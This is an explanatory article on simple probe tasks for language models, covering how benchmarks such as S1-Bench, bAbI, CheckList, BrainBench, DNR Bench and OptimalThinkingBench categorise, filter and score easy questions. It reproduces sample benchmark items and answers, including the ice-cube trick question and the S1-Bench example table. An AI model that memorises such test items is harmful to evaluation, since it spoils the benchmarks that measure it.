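# Simple probe tasks for language models: how easy questions are sorted into categories and what each category shows

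## What simple probe tasks are and how they are divided into categories

A simple probe task is a short question with a known, checkable answer, which an evaluator gives a language model to learn how the model behaves. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025) compiled one of the fullest collections, S1-Bench, in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*. It has 422 questions in English and Chinese. For example, a model has to recall which continent is the largest on Earth, count how many times the letter "y" occurs in "yes", and follow a format instruction to output the number "7" four times without separators. Another question tests coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing. The model has to identify what "it" refers to in "My computer is broken, and I need to fix it".

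Almost any literate adult can answer all four questions, and so can nearly every current language model. Evaluators still ask them, mainly because a failure is easy to interpret. When a model gets a competition problem wrong, the cause could be a misread condition, a missing fact, an algebra mistake or a bad plan. There are far fewer possible causes when a model miscounts the letter "y" in "yes".

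Frontier models still make such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 elementary prompts, some with images. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score that requires success across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the models are closer to perfect on plain text than the 85.8% average.

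The other reason to use easy questions is to check whether a model writes more than it needs to, since a correct answer should take few tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads and writes as single units. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its thinking before its final answer, and the tokens in that thinking are called thinking tokens. On S1-Bench, four small conventional models averaged 42 tokens per answer, while the 28 reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged about 578. Using many more thinking tokens than a question needs is called overthinking.

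(The word "probe" has another use in the field, for a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations. Probe tasks are unrelated to it. They involve only questions and answers.)

Evaluators sort easy questions into categories because a single average over a few hundred questions doesn't show which kinds a model gets wrong. Most sets have one level of categories, but S1-Bench has two. For example, its "analysis" category includes the subcategory "sentiment classification". What the categories represent varies a good deal between sets.

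### Prerequisite skills

The practice is older than today's language models. In 2015, Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published 20 "toy tasks", known as bAbI, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. They objected that each question in existing tests, which used school science exams and short stories, drew on several abilities at once, such as coreference, deduction and common sense, so a wrong answer did not reveal which one was missing. They borrowed from software testing the idea that each task should check one aspect of behaviour, as simply and as independently of the others as possible. Later tests could then combine several aspects.

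A small simulation, like an old text adventure game, generates the stories. Characters walk between rooms, pick things up and hand them to each other. The program tracks where everyone and everything is, so it can work out the correct answer to any question about the story. Answers are one word or a list of words, so they can be marked simply as right or wrong.

Task 7 tests counting. In the sample story, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, gets the milk and takes the apple, and the question is how many objects he is holding (two). Task 8, on lists and sets, uses the same sort of story, but the system has to name the objects. Tasks 11 and 13 test coreference. In task 11, Daniel is in the kitchen, "then he went to the studio", and the system has to say where Daniel is. Task 13 does the same with "they", which refers to two people.

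Weston and colleagues postulated that any system aiming at full understanding of text must do well on all 20 bAbI tasks. By that standard, a system that fails task 11 doesn't fully understand text, but passing shows only that it can follow a pronoun in a world of about 150 words, typically with four characters, six places and three objects. Unlike later probe tasks, bAbI supplies training examples for every task, so a system could learn this small world from scratch. Weston and colleagues also released a version with the English words scrambled so that humans can't read it, and a good learner should do about as well on that version. S1-Bench questions instead test what a trained model can already do.

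### Capabilities crossed with types of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a grid that pairs each skill with the kinds of question to ask about it. CheckList also borrows from software testing. Its rows are capabilities, initially ten, including vocabulary, negation, named entities, coreference and the order of events. Its columns are three types of test, and the evaluator tries to fill every cell that applies to the model being tested.

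A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers that all test one behaviour. For example, one test checks whether a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, can handle negation. A template with slots for the negation, the positive verb and the object generates many sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of which the classifier should label negative. Google's commercial classifier failed on 76.4% of these sentences. Minimum functionality tests are good at exposing shortcuts, which are cues that let a model give the right answer without the ability being tested.

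An invariance test changes a part of the input that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test makes a change that should have a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame." to the end of such a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance tests and most directional expectation tests need no answer key, because the evaluator compares two outputs of the same model.

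The results for named entities show why it helps to cross rows with columns. Google's classifier failed none of the minimum functionality tests in that row but 20.8% of the invariance tests, so an evaluator who used only the first column would have missed those failures. Two research models trained to spot duplicate questions scored about 91% on the usual dataset, yet they failed 79.0% and 96.6% of a coreference test in which the paired questions differed only in who would reject whom. These were small models built for one job, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still more useful than those figures. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

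Ribeiro and colleagues modelled the minimum functionality test on the unit test, a small automatic check that programmers write for one piece of code. In *Multi-LMentry*, Moroni, Aula-Blasco and colleagues (2025) extended the "unit test" idea across languages by rebuilding LMentry, an English benchmark of tasks that people find trivial. They wrote the tasks from scratch in nine languages: English, Basque, Brazilian Portuguese, Catalan, Galician, German, Italian, Korean and Spanish. To check that the tasks were trivial, they gave the Basque ones to people with only elementary Basque, who scored almost perfectly. The best open-weight multilingual models, whose weights anyone can download, still did worse than people in many of the languages. Testing in English alone cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks a skill or because it has a weak grasp of the language. If a model passes a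 task in English but fails the Basque version, it probably has the skill but doesn't know enough Basque.

### Traps

bAbI and CheckList sort questions by what a system needs in order to get them right. It is also possible to start from the wrong answers. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, gathered known failures of language models and grouped them by the tempting rule of thumb behind each error. The result is 20 categories of five questions. For every category Tang sets down the trap, the reason the tempting answer fails and the common sense that gets past it.

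One category is "implicit physical constraint". In one example, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the choice is between walking and sailing there. The correct answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. Another example is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street, where the short distance makes walking seem like the right answer. A second category covers broken devices, such as whether to google troubleshooting steps or call the provider when the internet connection is down. Other categories depend on stereotypes, such as the assumption that a surgeon must be a man, or on misreading a word like "exactly" as "at least".

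Sorting questions this way identifies the bad habit behind a model's failure. Under a label like "spatial reasoning", the boat and rental car questions would be grouped with others that models fail for quite different reasons, or don't fail at all. The drawback is that a category becomes outdated once models stop making the mistake it describes. The eight Claude and GPT models in Tang's test, some of them already old by then, averaged 40% on implicit physical constraints but 95% on questions about exponential growth. Tang suspects that models learned to handle exponential growth from classic puzzles in their training data, such as the one about lily pads doubling on a pond.

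The figures for single categories are rough. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the totals are based on 300 answers per model, or three per question and only fifteen per category. The study also has no formal human baseline, so the claim that any adult can answer the questions in seconds rests on Tang's judgement.

*DNR Bench* (the letters stand for "Don't Reason") sets its traps for reasoning models in particular. Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues (2025), in *DNR Bench*, wrote 150 prompts in five categories:

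- **Imaginary reference:** the prompt tells the model to modify "the snippet above", and there is no snippet.
- **Indifferent:** a long problem in algebraic geometry comes up in passing, and the actual question is how the model has been lately.
- **Math:** fifteen students must form equal groups of four with no remainder.
- **Redundant:** the question is convoluted or repetitive, with needless detail about how things are related.
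- **Unanswerable:** a story about a lakeside concert, sprinkled with small sums, ends by asking the colour of the stage curtains.

The right response to every prompt is short. The published version of *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) explains that each prompt should look just complex enough to set off deep reasoning, to test whether the model can tell that it isn't needed. Models often can't. On the curtain question, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 27,000 tokens and repeated one block of text 120 times, while GPT-4o, a conventional model, answered correctly in about 300 tokens. Hashemi and colleagues scored the models within a limit of 1,000 tokens, so DeepSeek-R1's 0% accuracy in four of the five categories reflects both wrong answers and answers that ran over the limit.

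### Skills, with traps forbidden

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach with S1-Bench. They required every question to be clear, unambiguous and "free of intentional traps", with an answer that is unique or easy to check, and they included a question only after four small models had answered it correctly every time. A reasoning model's wrong answers therefore can't be blamed on misleading wording, and the questions are easy enough that a correct answer shouldn't take 600 tokens.

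The categories are again skills, each with its own limit on difficulty. Reasoning questions need a minimal step of inference. Knowledge questions cover common facts that can be confirmed in a source like Wikipedia. Instruction-following questions contain a simple instruction without strict formatting requirements, and analysis questions include the answer in their text, often as one of two options. The table lists all 28 subcategories, with examples shortened from Zhang and colleagues.

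| Category | Subcategory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Numerical reasoning | What's two plus three? |
| Reasoning | Code reasoning | What does Python print for the length of "hello"? |
| Reasoning | Set reasoning | All squares are quadrilaterals. Is this square a quadrilateral? |
| Reasoning | Temporal reasoning | How many minutes equal 120 seconds? |
| Reasoning | Spatial reasoning | A bird flies above a tree. Where is the tree, relative to the bird? |
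| Reasoning | Causal reasoning | Magnetic fields magnetize iron. Is a nail left beside a strong magnet magnetized? |
| Reasoning | Natural law reasoning | Which is faster, an airplane or light? |
| Knowledge | Geometry facts | How many angles does a trapezoid have? |
| Knowledge | Geographic facts | Which is the largest continent on Earth? |
| Knowledge | Historical facts | Which country first invented paper? |
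| Knowledge | Biographical facts | Who proposed the theory of universal gravitation? |
| Knowledge | Measurement units | How many centimeters equal 1 meter? |
| Knowledge | Scientific notation | What is the chemical symbol for oxygen? |
| Knowledge | Creative authorship | Who is the author of *Hamlet*? |
| Instruction following | Repetition constraints | Output "7" four times, without separators. |
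| Instruction following | Length constraints | Output a four-digit number. |
| Instruction following | Character constraints | Output a number that begins with 8. |
| Instruction following | Counting constraints | Output how many times "y" occurs in "yes". |
| Instruction following | Transformation constraints | Output "good" in capital letters. |
| Instruction following | Sentence constraints | Give a sentence that contains "have lunch". |
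| Analysis | Sentiment classification | Is "I hate rainy days" positive or negative? |
| Analysis | Named entity recognition | In "Napoleon died in 1821", is "1821" a time or a place? |
| Analysis | Language classification | Is "hello" English or Japanese? |
| Analysis | Topic classification | Is "The stock market rose 2% today" about finance or technology? |
| Analysis | Intent recognition | Does "I'm sorry I'm late" apologize or blame? |
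| Analysis | Syntax classification | Is "Close the door!" imperative or interrogative? |
| Analysis | Grammar classification | Is "The apple was eaten" active or passive? |
| Analysis | Coreference resolution | In "My computer is broken, and I need to fix it", what is "it"? |

S1-Bench classifies letter counting as instruction following, along with tasks such as repeating a digit or capitalizing a word. A model that miscounts therefore loses marks for following instructions, even if it understood the instruction perfectly and replied with only a number. Other benchmarks classify counting differently. bAbI treats it as a separate skill, tested by counting objects in a story. BrainBench has a category for counting illusions, where the obvious arithmetic gives the wrong total, and *Humanity's First Exam* has one for counting objects in pictures.

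Some of the other categories are also hard to separate. Converting 120 seconds to minutes counts as reasoning, while converting a metre to centimetres counts as knowledge, and only results can show whether such similar tasks measure different things. OptimalThinkingBench, another benchmark, uses a different neutral scheme, dividing its easy questions by subject domain and type of answer rather than by skill.

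Kelly and colleagues also name their 20 subcategories after skills, such as colour identification. But one of their criteria for choosing prompts was "Shock Value", meaning that a frontier model's failure should be surprising. This probably favours questions that models miss, while the S1-Bench rules favour questions that models answer correctly.

### Easy questions and trick questions

A trick question looks easy, but its wording prompts a wrong answer. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. Its stated topics include "linguistic adversarial robustness (or trick questions)", social intelligence, and reasoning about space and time.

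One public question on SimpleBench's *Try Yourself* page is about Beth, who puts ice cubes in a frying pan. She adds four in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth. She added an average of five a minute while the pan was frying an egg. The question asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The correct answer is 0, because the ice has melted. The arithmetic gives 11 cubes for the third minute and 20 in total, and both numbers are among the answer options reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions*.

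A model that picks 20 has done the arithmetic correctly. It very likely has the fact about ice too and would produce it if asked directly, but the question resembled a word problem and the model answered it as one. Tang gives the same diagnosis for the boat and the rental car, that the model has the knowledge but fails to use it.

The *DNR Bench* results support this reading. Hashemi and colleagues ran their prompts a second time with a short preamble, which told the model to say so if a question was unanswerable or incorrect. GPT-4o went from 16% to 68% on the flawed maths problems. A preamble of a few lines does not teach a model arithmetic, so in many of those cases the model could already find the flaw and by default did not look for it. (Similarly, the standard SimpleBench prompt tells the model to pick "the most realistic answer", which is a fair hint that the ice has melted.)

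Easy questions contain no trap, so their wording can't explain a wrong answer. If a model names the wrong continent or outputs three sevens, the fault lies in the ability itself, in how reliably the model uses it from one try to the next, or in the thinking that came before the answer. Because there is no trap to notice, a correct answer is also unimpressive, and the number of tokens the model used is more interesting. Solving a trick question does show some alertness to the trap, unless the model saw the puzzle in training.

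People fall for trick questions too. The nine people in SimpleBench's human baseline averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1 has since scored 86.6%, according to Tabbit's summary of the leaderboard. When Hashemi and colleagues tried a sample of their prompts on coworkers, some tried to solve the impossible maths problems, and a few gave a definite answer. A model that scores below 100% on trick questions may therefore be performing like an ordinary person, but one that scores below 100% on S1-Bench would not be.

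Tang writes that any adult can answer BrainBench's questions without effort and that they are not "trick questions in the adversarial sense". That seems fair for people, but they are trick questions for language models, because Tang designed each one to trigger a particular wrong rule of thumb in them.

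## How easy questions are selected and scored

Language models can get questions wrong that people find trivial, so human judgement alone can't establish that a question is easy for a model. S1-Bench and OptimalThinkingBench therefore asked models each candidate question many times and kept it only if every answer was correct. The remaining questions are easy in practice, but excluding every question that the filtering models got wrong changes what the scores mean.

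### Building S1-Bench

Zhang and colleagues began with the subcategories. They took some from existing benchmarks and surveys, merged others and designed the rest. The general criteria (such as the ban on traps) and the limits for each category went into the instructions for the models that wrote and reviewed the questions. The work then had five steps:

1. Two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote 50 pairs of questions and answers for each subcategory, in English and Chinese. The answer in each pair is the reference answer, the one against which a judge later marks responses.
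2. Three graduate students and two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, assessed each pair independently. They looked for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and questions too similar to others in the set. The students then discussed the five assessments and decided whether to keep, change or drop the question.
3. Four small conventional models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered the remaining questions. These validator models, whose consistently correct answers certify that a question is easy, were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each of them answered every question 30 times, and GPT-4o marked the answers. A question passed only if all 30 were correct for each validator.
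4. Questions that failed went back to the two writing models with a request to make them easier, then through the review and the test again. If a question still failed after three rounds of simplification, it was out.
5. The students reread the finished set and removed any inconsistent questions.

The final set has 422 questions, 220 in English and 202 in Chinese, averaging about 14 tokens in length. The models that wrote the questions had produced at least 1,400 pairs for the 28 subcategories, so fewer than a third were kept.

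Some questions, such as a request for a four-digit number, have many correct answers. For these, the reference answer is one example followed by a note on what else counts as correct.

S1-Bench uses GPT-4o to review candidate questions, mark the validators' answers, and mark the answers of the reasoning models being tested. If GPT-4o misinterprets a question, it may well do so at all three stages, so the students' reviews are an important safeguard.

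### Building OptimalThinkingBench

The other benchmark, *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025), used no human reviewers. It has an easy half that detects overthinking and a hard half that detects too little thinking. The easy questions are generated automatically so that anyone can make a new set when models improve or the old questions leak into training data.

Each of 72 subject domains, from mechanics to musicology and veterinary medicine, was paired with four types of answer: a number, a multiple-choice option, a word or short phrase, and a longer open-ended answer. For each of the 288 combinations, a model wrote up to five questions with reference answers. The prompt specified questions that need no more than 10 to 20 thinking tokens. It also included an example of a bad numeric question, how many people have diabetes worldwide, which is bad because the number changes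 every year and estimates differ.

A model then answered each question eight times, and a judge compared each answer with the reference answer. The question stayed if all eight matched. This left 1,327 general questions, about 330 for each type of answer. Aggarwal and colleagues also added 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH, an existing set of competition problems, without applying this filter.

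Llama 4 Maverick served as the writer, the filter and the judge. At most 1,440 general questions went into the filter, so at least 92% of them passed. A much smaller share of questions survived in S1-Bench, probably for several reasons, including four validators instead of one, more tries, and reviewers who rejected near-duplicates.

Aggarwal and colleagues argue that eight matching answers show that the reference answer is correct and that the question is clear and easy. The argument is strongest for easiness, at least for Maverick. It is weaker for correctness, because a model that has learned something false can put it in the reference answer and then repeat it eight times. Such errors seem to be rare, since Claude Sonnet 4, a model from a different company, matched the reference answers 99.3% of the time in its thinking mode, on a score that includes the maths problems.

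Clarity is the least secure of the three. One question that passed the filter asks which atmospheric layer shields the planet from ultraviolet light, and the reference answer is the ozone layer. A reasoning model alternated between "ozone layer" and "stratosphere", chose the stratosphere because it is the atmospheric layer that contains the ozone, and was marked wrong. Both answers are defensible, though Aggarwal and colleagues present this as overthinking that led to a wrong answer. Maverick's eight answers agreed, presumably because it interpreted the question the same way each time, so the filter missed the ambiguity.

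### What a perfect record proves

If a model has the same chance *p* of answering a question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, it gets *n* tries in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. The table shows this probability for the eight tries in OptimalThinkingBench, the 30 tries of one S1-Bench validator, and the 120 tries of all four validators if they have the same *p*.

| Chance of a correct answer on each try | All 8 correct | All 30 correct | All 120 correct |
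|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.04 | below 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Requiring correct answers on all eight tries is a fairly loose filter, because a question that the model gets wrong one time in ten still has a 43% chance of passing. Requiring thirty correct answers out of thirty usually excludes such a question, but one that the model gets right 99% of the time passes about three times in four. S1-Bench is even stricter because it uses four validators, and a question that each of them gets right 95% of the time has almost no chance of passing.

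The S1-Bench tries were not really independent, though. Zhang and colleagues took ten answers from each validator at each of the temperatures 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of tokens. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so its ten answers are nearly identical and amount to about one try. That leaves 21 tries per validator instead of 30, and a question that a validator answers correctly 95% of the time would pass that validator with probability 0.34 instead of 0.21. Even at 0.2 and 0.4 a model mostly gives the same answer, so the true figure is probably above 0.34.

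### The validators as a baseline

The validators, which are small conventional models, score 100% on S1-Bench because any question they missed had to be simplified or dropped. Other models can match that score but not beat it, so the lower scores of some reasoning models do not show that the validators are better at easy questions. The dropped questions may include some that a reasoning model would have answered correctly.

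This is a selection effect, and its size depends on how often the validators would make mistakes if they took the test again. OptimalThinkingBench gives some indication, because Maverick took the test it had filtered. It scored 95.7%, although it had answered every general question correctly eight times out of eight during filtering. The score also includes 133 unfiltered maths problems, but they are unlikely to explain the shortfall, since Aggarwal and colleagues found that models did better on maths than on the general questions.

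For S1-Bench the effect should be smaller. A rough upper estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession. If every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, then after *n* correct answers out of *n* the chance that the next one is correct is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

The estimated chance that the next answer is correct is 90% after eight correct answers and about 97% after 30. The starting assumption behind these estimates is too pessimistic for questions this simple, which most models would get right anyway, so selection probably inflates the validators' score by much less than three percentage points.

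Zhang and colleagues checked for bias more directly by giving the questions to five larger conventional models that had not served as validators. All five scored above 99.7% at each of the three temperatures. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 scored 100%, and Qwen2.5-32B gave about one wrong answer in 4,220. Qwen2.5-14B scored about 99.76%, the score for missing the same one of the 422 questions every time.

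These five models are not fully independent of the selection. Qwen2.5-72B helped write the questions, an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 reviewed them, and the other three are larger models from the same families as the validators. A small model from an unrelated family would have been a better test. Still, the results make it unlikely that the questions suit only the four validators.

The choice of baseline matters most where the gaps are small. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, answered 99.57% of questions correctly, which is 0.43 points below the validators but only 0.19 points below Qwen2.5-14B, a conventional model of the same family and size. Changing the baseline therefore removes more than half of the apparent loss. Larger gaps remain after this correction. Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that Nvidia trained from one of the validators, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86%, and selection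 can't plausibly account for a drop of 14 points.

The comparison of response lengths is more reliable, because the filter selected questions by whether the answers were correct, regardless of how long the answers were. The five larger models averaged between 40 and 80 tokens per response, close to the validators' 42 and far below the hundreds that reasoning models use.

### Accuracy over repeated tries

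Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from every reasoning model, at a temperature of 0.6, and calculated two kinds of accuracy from them. Let *k* be the number of sampled answers, and let *p*ᵢ be 1 if answer *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For a single question,

$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i \qquad\qquad \text{acc@}k=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

The benchmark score is the average over all questions, so pass@1 is the share of all sampled answers that are correct, and acc@k is the share of questions on which all *k* answers are correct. If a model gets a question right four times out of five, the question adds 0.8 to the pass@1 total and nothing to the acc@5 total.

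The gap between the two scores shows whether a model's mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated on certain questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, had a pass@1 of 81.5% and an acc@5 of 54.5%. If every question were equally hard for it, it would be expected to answer about 36% of them (0.815 to the fifth power), or about 150 questions, correctly all five times. It did so on 230 questions.

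The model's errors must therefore cluster on certain questions. It gave about 390 wrong answers, all on the other 192 questions, an average of two wrong answers out of five. At the opposite extreme, if it always failed certain questions and never failed the rest, acc@5 would equal pass@1, at 81.5%. The actual acc@5 lies between the two extremes, so the model has weak spots, but it also gets many of the questions it misses right on other attempts. An evaluator who asked each question only once could not distinguish these cases.

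### Format accuracy and response length

A reasoning model is supposed to end its thinking with a marker, which software uses to separate the thinking from the final answer. Format accuracy is the share of responses that follow this pattern:

$$\text{format accuracy}=\frac{\text{responses with exactly one end marker and a non-empty answer after it}}{\text{all responses}}$$

A response can contain the correct answer and still be marked wrong because it is malformed. The reasoning model s1.1-7B had a pass@1 of 96.7% under loose scoring, which accepts malformed responses if they contain a readable correct answer, and 88.6% under strict scoring, which marks all malformed responses wrong. Nearly all of the difference came from the 8% of responses in which the model wrote the end marker more than once. The strict score is the relevant one for building software on top of the model, but the loose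 score is a fairer measure of whether it can answer questions such as which continent is largest.

Response length is the average number of tokens in a response, including the thinking and the answer. Models split text into tokens differently, so Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5's tokenizer to count them all. They left out responses that never ended, which lowers the average for models that get stuck. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 490 tokens, but 2.4% of its responses never ended. If each of those counted as 10,000 tokens, a cap that Zhang and colleagues used in a related test, the average would be about 720.

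### Accuracy under a thinking budget

S1-Bench reports accuracy and length separately, which leaves open how to rank a model that is slightly more accurate but much more long-winded. Aggarwal and colleagues combined them. They first defined the accuracy under a budget of *t* thinking tokens, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the model used fewer than *t* tokens to reach it:

$$\text{OAA}_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\cdot\mathbb{1}(\tau_i<t)$$

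Here *n* is the number of questions, *c*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *τ*ᵢ is the number of thinking tokens. The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. (OAA is short for "overthinking-adjusted accuracy".)

Any single budget would be arbitrary. With a budget of 50 tokens most reasoning models would score about zero, and with 50,000 almost nothing would count as overthinking. The final score is therefore the average over all budgets from zero up to a limit, which Aggarwal and colleagues set at 1,000 tokens. This is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, and it simplifies to a sum over the questions:

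$$\text{AUC}_{\text{OAA}}=\frac{1}{t_{\max}}\int_0^{t_{\max}}\text{OAA}_t\,dt=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\cdot\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{\tau_i}{t_{\max}}\right)$$

Each correct answer starts with one point and loses a thousandth of a point for every thinking token. A correct answer after 235 thinking tokens scores 0.765, because it doesn't count under budgets up to 235 tokens but does count under the remaining 765 budgets. A correct answer after 1,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong one.

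Because the penalty stops increasing at 1,000 tokens, the score can't be calculated from a model's average length. OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 thinking tokens, with an accuracy of 97.5%. If it had used exactly 235 every time, it would have scored 74.6%, but it scored 78.6%. The gap is larger for Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 706 tokens. It would have scored 29% if every answer had been that long, but it scored 71.3%. Most of its answers must have been short, with a minority running to thousands of tokens.

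The score counts only tokens that a model explicitly marks as thinking. Lengthy reasoning in a conventional model's visible answer does not affect its score, whereas S1-Bench would count those tokens.

For the benchmark as a whole, Aggarwal and colleagues combine the score from the easy half with the accuracy on the hard half, *A*, using the harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{AUC}_{\text{OAA}}\cdot A}{\text{AUC}_{\text{OAA}}+A}$$

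The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the easy and hard halves, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Maverick scored 95.7% on the easy half and 16.3% on the hard half, which gave it an overall score of 27.9%. A model therefore can't do well overall by answering everything quickly.

### How far to trust a model judge

All of these formulas require deciding whether each answer is correct. Simple text matching often fails because a correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Asia", "It's Asia" or "The largest continent is Asia, at about 44 million square kilometres". Both benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that marks other models' answers.

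Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with people. They drew 20 answers at random from each of 32 models, which made 640, and three of the authors marked them independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. The agreement between GPT-4o and the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

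Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A kappa of 0.83 is high by the usual standards, but on an easy set the judge and the humans would agree on most answers by chance. If each accepted 95% of the 640 answers, roughly the average accuracy of the models tested, chance agreement would be 90.5%. A kappa of 0.83 would then mean that they agreed on about 98.4% of the answers and disagreed on about ten. Only about 32 answers would be wrong, so there would be about one disagreement for every three wrong answers. The judge is accurate enough to distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 99%, but not to rank models that differ by a few tenths of a point, as many of the best ones do.

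The judge's instructions are also lenient. GPT-4o must accept an answer "as long as it contains the ground truth", regardless of length, extra information or reasonable uncertainty. This works well for knowledge questions, where added detail doesn't make a correct fact wrong. It works less well for format constraints, which are instructions about the form of the output. If the task is to output "7" four times without separators, a response that discusses the request for a paragraph and then prints 7777 should pass because it contains the reference answer, even though it would be a failure for someone who wanted to paste the output into a form.

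Zhang and colleagues excluded strict formatting requirements from their instruction-following questions, so the lenient marking fits the design. The scores in that category show whether the requested output appears somewhere in the final answer, but not whether the model produced only that output. The same lenient marking applied to the validators, so their perfect record on these questions has the same limit.

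The judge in OptimalThinkingBench has a narrower task. It receives the final answer, where the software can extract it, and decides only whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. It is instructed not to solve the question itself. This prevents it from replacing a correct reference answer with its own mistake, but it also means that a correct response, such as "stratosphere", is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong or incomplete.

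Scorers can avoid relying on a model judge's discretion by listing every acceptable answer in advance. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, did this by hand for their corrected reading questions. For a question about how many scoring drives took place in the first half of a football game, they accepted "1", "one", "1 scoring drive" and "one scoring drive". This method is slow, but it suits small sets of easy questions better than most other sets.

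### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect judge will mark correct responses wrong if the reference answer is wrong, and this distorts results most on easy question sets. Suppose 2% of the reference answers are wrong and every correct response to those questions is marked wrong. If a model truly fails 40% of the questions, only about 3% of its apparent errors come from wrong reference answers. If it truly fails 0.5%, about 80% of them do.

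Vendrow and colleagues found much the same pattern in real benchmarks. They took questions from 15 older ones that developers had largely retired because models scored around 90 to 95% on them. It was common to assume that the remaining errors were mostly flaws in the questions. To find out, they gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got "wrong". (For one set of questions about images, they relabelled everything by hand.)

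Some questions were fine but had the wrong reference answer. In one, a person has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there are, but the reference answer was 2. Other questions were flawed. In one, the number of cattle stalls changed from ten to twenty halfway through, and another referred to a pair of equations that was missing. In a reading test, someone had changed one word to make a question "unanswerable", producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

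Vendrow and colleagues corrected the wrong reference answers and removed the broken questions. They call the cleaned sets "platinum benchmarks", meaning that a model can score 100% on them and every error is the model's own. The table covers the six maths sets, roughly from easiest to hardest. SingleOp problems need a single operation, GSM8K has primary-school word problems, and the last set is at high-school level.

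| Benchmark | Flawed questions | Share of model errors caused by flaws |
|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | 9 of 159 | 90% |
| SingleEq | 9 of 109 | 93% |
| MultiArith | 6 of 174 | 89% |
| SVAMP | 30 of 300 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 27 of 300 | 48% |
| MMLU High School Math | 2 of 270 | 5% |

On the three easiest sets, about nine out of ten apparent errors were not errors by the model. Difficulty only partly explains why the share of these false errors varies between sets, because the high-school set also has far fewer flawed questions than the others. But SingleOp has a lower rate of flawed questions than GSM8K and still a much higher share of false errors, because the models made hardly any real errors on it.

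S1-Bench has some protection against wrong reference answers. A question with one would normally fail the validator test, because the validators' correct answers wouldn't match it. It would remain only if all four validators made the same mistake and the students missed it too. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B also matched the reference answers on all 422 questions, five times out of five. If any reference answers are still wrong, these two models give the same wrong answers, and a model that answers those questions correctly loses marks.

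Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that their method of comparing models' answers can't expose a flaw that every model overlooks. If all the models read an ambiguous question the way its writer did, they don't disagree and nobody inspects the question, so the counts of flawed questions are minimums. Human reviewers also make mistakes. On 100 of the high-school problems, the corrections could be compared with those of MMLU-Redux, an earlier project in which experts rechecked the answers. The two differed on one problem, where an MMLU-Redux expert had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

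The platinum method and S1-Bench also treat failed questions differently. When a model gets a question wrong, Vendrow and colleagues have a person check whether the question is sound, and they keep it if it is. S1-Bench instead simplifies or drops the question. Both approaches remove bad questions, but only the platinum method keeps sound ones that models unexpectedly fail.

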